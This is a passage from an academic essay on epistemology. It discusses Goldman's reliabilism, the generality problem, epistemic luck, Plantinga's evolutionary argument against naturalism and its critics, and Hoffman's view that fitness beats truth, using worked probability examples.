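We should judge them together, because the draw alone didn't cause the belief. Until number 614 passed, the chemist was only considering that it might work. Goldman's theory allows for this, since his examples of inputs to reasoning include "entertained hypotheses" as well as earlier beliefs.

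Goldman says that knowledge needs a reliable history all the way back, not just a sound last step. He contrasts his theory with *terminal-phase reliabilism*, on which good reasoning from unjustified beliefs would be enough. The chemist's history begins unreliably, with a draw from a hat, but an unreliable beginning does harm when someone reasons from a false belief and carries the error into the conclusion. The chemist never used the drawn hypothesis as a premise, and if number 614 had been useless, it would almost certainly have failed a test.

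We can't judge reliability from the tests alone, either. Suppose the hat holds 100,000 slips, but still only ten name compounds that work. After three passes, number 614 now has a 29% chance of working, although the compound and the tests are the same. Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, distinguish the chance that a person will believe something if it is true from the chance that it is true if the person believes it. The first is like a test's power and tends to be stable. The second, which is what Goldman means by reliability, changes with the base rate.

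### The generality problem

Reliabilists also have to specify how broadly to describe a process. Conee and Feldman press this as an objection in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. In one of their examples, Smith looks out of the window on a sunny afternoon and forms the belief that there is a maple tree near the house. The process Smith uses can be described as perception, as vision, or as vision of a maple tree in sunshine. Each description covers a different set of beliefs, and the share of true beliefs differs from set to set. Goldman had already noticed that if a description is so narrow that it fits only one belief, the process counts as either perfectly reliable or completely unreliable.

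Suppose the tinted compounds, which are useless but pass every test, have a tint too faint for the chemist to see. A belief that a surviving compound works is then right only a third of the time, however many tests the compound has passed, while a belief that an *untinted* surviving compound works is almost always right. Number 614 is untinted, though the chemist can't tell. The chemist's method is therefore 33% reliable if we describe it as trusting surviving compounds, and nearly 100% reliable if we describe it as trusting untinted ones.

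One reply is to leave out anything that played no part in producing the belief, such as the color of Smith's socks. The philosopher James Beebe would also keep dividing a psychological process into narrower types until further division no longer changes the share of true beliefs. This would separate tinted compounds from untinted ones. Critics answer that it could also separate true beliefs from false ones, which would make every true belief perfectly reliable.

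Others rely on common sense. Martin Jönsson showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and asked how they had formed their beliefs. People tended to answer with the same verbs, and they were more likely to call a belief justified if they thought the process was reliable. This is some evidence about how people judge beliefs, but it doesn't prove that they judge correctly. Juan Comesaña argues that rival theories have the same problem, because they also have to explain what it means to base a belief on evidence.

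For the chemist, the most useful description includes the hat and the passes but not the invisible tint. It gives 33%, and a chemist who knew about the tint but couldn't see it should also bet at that probability. But this choice of description depends on what the chemist can detect, and Goldman wanted a theory in which a belief can be justified even if the believer can't tell that it is. Choosing the right group when calculating a base rate poses much the same problem, and nobody has a general solution to either.

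### Harmless and harmful luck

Some luck is compatible with knowledge. *Review of Duncan Pritchard, Epistemic Luck* gives two examples, an archaeologist who happens upon an important find and a detective who stumbles across a clue. In 1992 the philosopher Mylan Engel distinguished *evidential luck*, or luck in having the evidence, from *veritic luck*, or luck in being right given that evidence. For example, a bank teller happens to look up just as a robber's mask slips, and sees that the robber is the bank's president. The teller was lucky to see his face, but was not lucky to be right after seeing it. In *Epistemic Luck*, Pritchard also finds several kinds of luck compatible with knowledge.

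A random generator introduces evidential luck. The chemist was lucky to draw number 614 and so get evidence about a compound that works. Once the compound had passed three times, it took little further luck for the chemist's belief to be true.

A weak test introduces veritic luck. If a thief throws dice to find a code that opens the worn lock, and concludes that it is the owner's code, the thief will be wrong ten times out of eleven. When the code is the owner's, the thief has a true belief but not knowledge. The generator can also contribute to this kind of luck, because a test strict enough for a hat with 1,000 slips may be too weak for one with 100,000.

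Hamid Vahid thinks that evidential luck also destroys knowledge when a person could easily have held the same belief without justification. But the teller could easily have been looking at the cash drawer, so Vahid's rule implies that the teller doesn't know who the robber is. That seems wrong, and it would be just as wrong to deny the chemist knowledge because another slip might have come out of the hat.

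Pritchard defines veritic luck without mentioning evidence. On his account, a true belief is lucky if it would have been false in nearly all similar situations in which the person formed it in the same way. This definition needs care when the fact could not easily have been different. If the owner's code has been 7294 for years, then "7294 is the owner's code" is true in every similar situation, even for a thief who got it by throwing dice. To count the thief's belief as lucky, we have to consider the other codes the thief could easily have rolled and believed to be correct. In a related example from Goldman, someone who reaches a theorem by hopelessly confused reasoning has an unjustified belief, even though it could not have been false.

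### Norman the clairvoyant

The chemist knows that the test is strict, but animals and small children know nothing about how reliable their eyes are. Laurence BonJour's objection to reliabilism raises the question of whether this matters. He imagines Norman, who is perfectly clairvoyant but has no evidence that he or anyone else has this power. One day Norman finds himself believing that the president is in New York. The belief is true and comes from a reliable process, yet most people feel that Norman isn't justified in holding it.

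Jack Lyons replies that beliefs formed without conscious reasoning are justified only if they come from a system that developed through learning and inborn constraints. This condition allows for eyesight but rules out clairvoyance acquired from radioactive waste. On this view, a child can know that there is a dog in the room without any theory of vision. But the child's eyesight still has to be reliable, and it came from mutation and natural selection. Selection keeps whatever helps animals survive and reproduce, and it isn't obvious that this includes true beliefs.

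### Plantinga's tiger

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga has argued since the 1990s that we can't rely on it to do so. In Plantinga, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, the target is not evolution but the combination of evolution with *naturalism*, the belief that there is no God or anything like God. The argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection rewards behaviour, and affects beliefs only through their connection with behaviour.
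2. If naturalism and evolution are both true, the probability that our faculties are reliable is therefore low or unknown.
3. Anyone who accepts both and sees this has a reason to doubt that their own faculties are reliable.
4. That is a reason to doubt every belief those faculties produce, including the belief in naturalism and evolution.

To support the first step, Plantinga quotes the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who wrote that a nervous system's main job is to get the body where it needs to be and that "truth, whatever that is, definitely takes the hindmost." Darwin had a similar worry and asked whether anyone would trust the convictions of a monkey's mind.

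For the second step, Plantinga imagines creatures like us on another planet and considers four ways their beliefs might relate to their behaviour. Their beliefs might not cause behaviour at all. Or a belief, which for a materialist is a structure of neurons, might cause behaviour through its electrical and chemical properties, while its *content*, or what the creature takes to be true, makes no difference. Beliefs might also influence behaviour through their content but do more harm than good, which Plantinga thinks unlikely enough to ignore. Finally, beliefs might influence behaviour through their content and be useful, as common sense suggests.

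Plantinga gives a 70% probability to the view that content makes no difference and 30% to the commonsense view. He puts the chance of reliable faculties at 20% in the first case and 90% in the second, so the overall chance is:

0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41

He calls the idea of exact numbers laughable and wants to show only that the probability is below half or impossible to estimate. The result depends mostly on the 70% chance that content makes no difference. If we put that chance at only 10%, the same formula would give 83%.

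Plantinga argues that even the commonsense view doesn't guarantee true beliefs, because different beliefs can lead to the same action when combined with different desires. A prehistoric man named Paul meets a hungry tiger and runs. He may want to live and believe the tiger is dangerous. But he may instead want to pet the tiger and believe the best way to do so is to run away from it, or he may think the tiger is the starting signal for a race. Paul might even have false beliefs about everything. If he thinks all plants are witches, his belief that "that witch is tall" is false, but it serves him as well as the belief that the tree is tall.

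Plantinga supports the third step with an analogy. You buy a thermometer, then learn that the factory's owner hates technology and deliberately makes some of the thermometers unreliable. You can't say how likely yours is to work, but you no longer have good reason to trust it. If the doubt is about your own faculties, you can't remove it by having scientists test them, because you would need those faculties to read the results.

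### Is truth the easiest way to survive?

Fitelson and Sober object that Plantinga considers every belief we can imagine, whereas selection can act only on variants that actually arise. Machine guns would have helped zebras against lions, but zebras didn't evolve them because that variant never arose. Similarly, false beliefs about witches would have worked as well as true ones about trees, but that doesn't show that any of our ancestors had a brain that produced the false ones.

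True beliefs also work in more situations. A Paul who thinks that running away is the way to pet an animal will run from the puppy he wants to pet, and won't warn his children about the tiger. He needs a different false belief for each combination of circumstances and desires. With ten facts and ten aims, he might need a hundred false beliefs, whereas ten true ones could serve every aim. A brain that represents the facts once and uses them for many purposes is probably easier to evolve than one that stores a hundred useful false beliefs.

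The belief in witches avoids this difficulty because it is wrong in the same way everywhere. But it works only because Paul is right about where the "witches" stand, how tall they are and which ones bear fruit. His mistake about what they are never affects what he does. Plantinga counts nearly all of Paul's beliefs as false, but Paul could still give someone accurate directions to the nearest fruit tree.

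Plantinga also argues that the content of a belief makes no difference to behaviour. Law (2012) replies in *Naturalism, Evolution and True Belief* that selection could favour true beliefs even if that is true. Suppose that people who want water and have a certain brain structure usually walk five miles south. That structure is much more likely to be the belief that there is water to the south than the belief that there is water to the north. What a brain structure makes people do is part of our grounds for saying which belief it is, so selection for the walk that leads to water also selects for the true belief.

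Plantinga answers that even if a belief's content consists only of its physical properties, those properties would cause the same behaviour whether the belief was true or false. He therefore gives each belief an even chance of being true. For a creature with 1,000 independent beliefs, the chance that at least three-quarters are true is then less than 1 in 10^58.

Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, accept that a belief's truth doesn't affect the behaviour it causes, but deny that truth therefore has no effect on selection. Someone who believes that a mushroom is safe will eat it whether or not it is poisonous, but eating it is good for them only if the belief is true. Selection depends on what happens to them after they eat it.

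This seems to be the right answer for beliefs about mushrooms. Also, the figure of 1 in 10^58 is so low mostly because it assumes that beliefs are independent, though many come from the same eyes and the same memory. If the 1,000 beliefs came in ten equal groups, and the beliefs in each group were either all true or all false, the chance that at least three-quarters were true would still be low, at about 5%.

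### Doubting everything at once

Fitelson and Sober argue that even if Plantinga is right that reliable faculties are improbable given naturalism and evolution, people can still have other evidence that their faculties are reliable. The chance of drawing the seven of diamonds from a full deck is 1 in 52, but someone who draws it doesn't conclude that the deck is faulty. An unknown probability doesn't undermine a belief either. Few people could say how probable special relativity is given that birds fly, but that is no reason to doubt the theory.

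They also point out that doubting whether most of our beliefs are true doesn't require doubting all of them. Someone with a reason to doubt that 90% of their beliefs are true may have no reason to doubt that half are. A single number also describes the mind's reliability poorly, because people may be very reliable about nearby objects and much less reliable about theology. A theory that gave each of 100 claims about human reliability a 99% probability would be a good theory, but if the claims were independent, it would give only a 37% probability to all of them being true.

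In *Probability and defeaters* (2003), Plantinga conceded an error in a preliminary argument that naturalism and evolution are probably not both true, but maintained that the main argument was unaffected. His strongest answer to the appeal to other evidence is that all of it comes through the faculties in question, which nobody can inspect without using them, whereas someone who draws the seven of diamonds can look at the card.

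Everyone has to rely on human reason when defending it. Fitelson and Sober note that this includes a believer who concludes that reason is trustworthy because an honest God designed it. If trusting a faculty required an independent guarantee that it is reliable, nobody could justifiably trust any of theirs. Without that requirement, we can use evidence about particular faculties to decide which ones to trust and how far.

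### When fitness beats truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman's view of perception is at least as sceptical as Plantinga's. Mark et al. (2010) compare perception to the icons on a computer's desktop. A file isn't blue or rectangular, but a blue rectangular icon helps you use it, partly by hiding the complicated truth. In *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?*, Hoffman, Singh and Mark report simulations in which creatures that saw the world accurately could die out in competition with creatures whose perceptions were tuned to survival.

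For example, suppose a creature has to choose between two pools. Each pool's saltiness is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the creature thrives only between 25 and 75. It can see just two colours. If one colour means "below 50" and the other means "above 50", the colours correctly separate less salty pools from saltier ones, but half the pools of each colour are bad, so the creature chooses well only 50% of the time. If one colour instead means "between 25 and 75" and the other means "anything else", it chooses well 75% of the time and fails only when both pools are bad. A creature with the second kind of vision will have more offspring, even though it can't tell fresh water from brine.

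*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2020) proves a general theorem of this kind. It shows that a strategy that maximises expected payoff does better than one that estimates the true state of the world. However, the truth-seeking strategy is rather crude, because it picks the most probable state and treats it as certain. If a berry is 60% likely to be harmless and 40% likely to be deadly, an animal using this strategy would assume it is harmless and eat it. An animal with accurate beliefs about both probabilities would leave the berry alone, as the payoff-maximiser does.

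Other critics reply that animals use the same perceptions for many goals, and that these goals can change much faster than eyes can evolve. For example, the creature might sometimes have a wound that heals only in water saltier than 50.

| What the creature sees | Success when it needs 25 to 75 | Success when it needs more than 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Two colours, divided at 50 | 50% | 75% |
| Two colours, one for 25 to 75 and one for the rest | 75% | 50% |
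| Four colours, divided at 25, 50 and 75 | 75% | 75% |

To do as well as possible at both goals, the creature has to distinguish four levels of saltiness. A third goal with a different cutoff would require a fifth level. With more goals, the most useful set of colours becomes more like an accurate scale. This explains why an animal with varied needs would usually do better with roughly accurate eyes. It doesn't prove that perception reveals everything, since an animal has no use for differences that affect none of its goals, and finer perception uses energy.

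The strongest version of Hoffman's view also has a problem like the one Plantinga finds in naturalism. The theorem is mathematics, but the evidence that animals evolved comes from looking at fossils, bones and living things. The less we can learn about such things by looking at them, the less reason we have to apply the theorem to ourselves.

### Why nervous animals survive

Selection can also favour error when one kind of mistake is far more harmful than another. Suppose an animal hears 1,000 rustles in the grass, and a predator causes ten of them. Running away uses one unit of energy, and failing to run from a predator does as much harm as losing 1,000 units. A careful animal detects 90% of predators and mistakes 10% of harmless rustles for predators. A nervous one detects 99% but is wrong about 30% of harmless rustles.

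| Animal | Times it runs | Predators missed | Rustles judged correctly | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never runs | 0 | 10 | 99% | 10,000 |
| Careful | 108 | 1 | 90% | 1,108 |
| Nervous | 307 | 0.1 | 70% | 407 |
| Always runs | 1,000 | 0 | 1% | 1,000 |

The animal that never runs is right most often but does worst. The nervous animal does best, even though 97% of its alarms are false. It does much better than the animal that runs from everything, so it still benefits from good hearing. Selection has favoured an ability to detect predators, but with a strong bias towards false alarms.

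But a false alarm doesn't require a false belief. An animal might run because it believes there is a predator, or because it believes there is a small chance of one and that running is worth it. It would behave the same way in either case, so we can't tell from the table which belief would evolve.

Useful mistakes are also easier to invent than to find. A 2019 comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports mentions Christopher Peacocke's imaginary prey animal, which sees a predator 30 feet away as only 20 feet away and so escapes sooner. The comment contrasts this with Adrienne Prettyman's work on real cases in which human vision systematically distorts space and thereby helps people tell things apart. Boudry and Vlerick accept that some false beliefs can arise because some errors do more harm than others, but say that beliefs that are useful *because* they are false have proved hard to find.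 They quote Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett's view that survival's "exchange rate with truth is likely to be fair in most circumstances".

### Measuring an illusion

Evolution gives us a fairly good reason to trust our everyday beliefs. Our ancestors repeatedly had to judge where things were, what was edible and who was angry, and serious mistakes could kill them. We should be more careful about beliefs where a false alarm did little harm, and about modern situations that our ancestors never met.

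Evolution provides much less reason to trust people's first thoughts about theoretical subjects. Plantinga notes that almost nobody needs to prove Gödel's theorems to survive and reproduce. But scientists don't have to rely on first thoughts. Boudry and Vlerick point to instruments, mathematics, written records and cooperation over many generations, which can all correct an individual's mistakes. Their best example is the theory of evolution itself. People tend to think that each species has a fixed essence and that complicated organs have a designer. The theory contradicts both intuitions, so biologists can't have accepted it just because it came naturally.

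We can use a faulty faculty to discover its own faults, as an optical illusion shows. Two lines of equal length look unequal when one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has arrowheads pointing inwards. A ruler shows that they are equal. We read the ruler with the same eyes, but checking whether the end of a line meets a mark doesn't require the judgement of length that the arrowheads distort.

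Plantinga would object that this is still circular. Jonathan Vogel's story of Roxanne raises a similar worry. She reads her petrol gauge, concludes each time that the tank is as full as the gauge indicates, and decides that the gauge is accurate because its readings always match her conclusions. Her check is worthless because it could never have shown the gauge to be wrong. Checking our eyes with a ruler is different, because the measurement could have contradicted what we saw, and in fact it did. Such checks can't rule out that all our faculties are wrong together, but they can reveal particular faults and sometimes let us correct them.

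Correcting errors requires faculties that are at least somewhat reliable and don't all fail in the same way. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority has about a 98% chance of being right. If they have all inherited the same optical illusion, asking more people doesn't help, and they need a different method, such as measuring with a ruler, to find the error.

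Many philosophical beliefs cannot be checked against independent evidence. Whether numbers or God exist made no obvious difference to whether our ancestors escaped tigers, and no experiment is likely to settle either question. Reasoning may still help, since, as Fitelson and Sober point out, the same rule of logic may be useful for both avoiding tigers and doing quantum physics. But a valid argument can start from false premises, and philosophical premises often can't be checked independently either. Plantinga's doubt therefore applies more strongly to naturalism, which is a philosophical belief, than to evolution, which biologists have tested in many ways. It applies just as strongly to theism. Plantinga notes that naturalists consider religious belief false but useful for survival, and his argument does not show that they are wrong.
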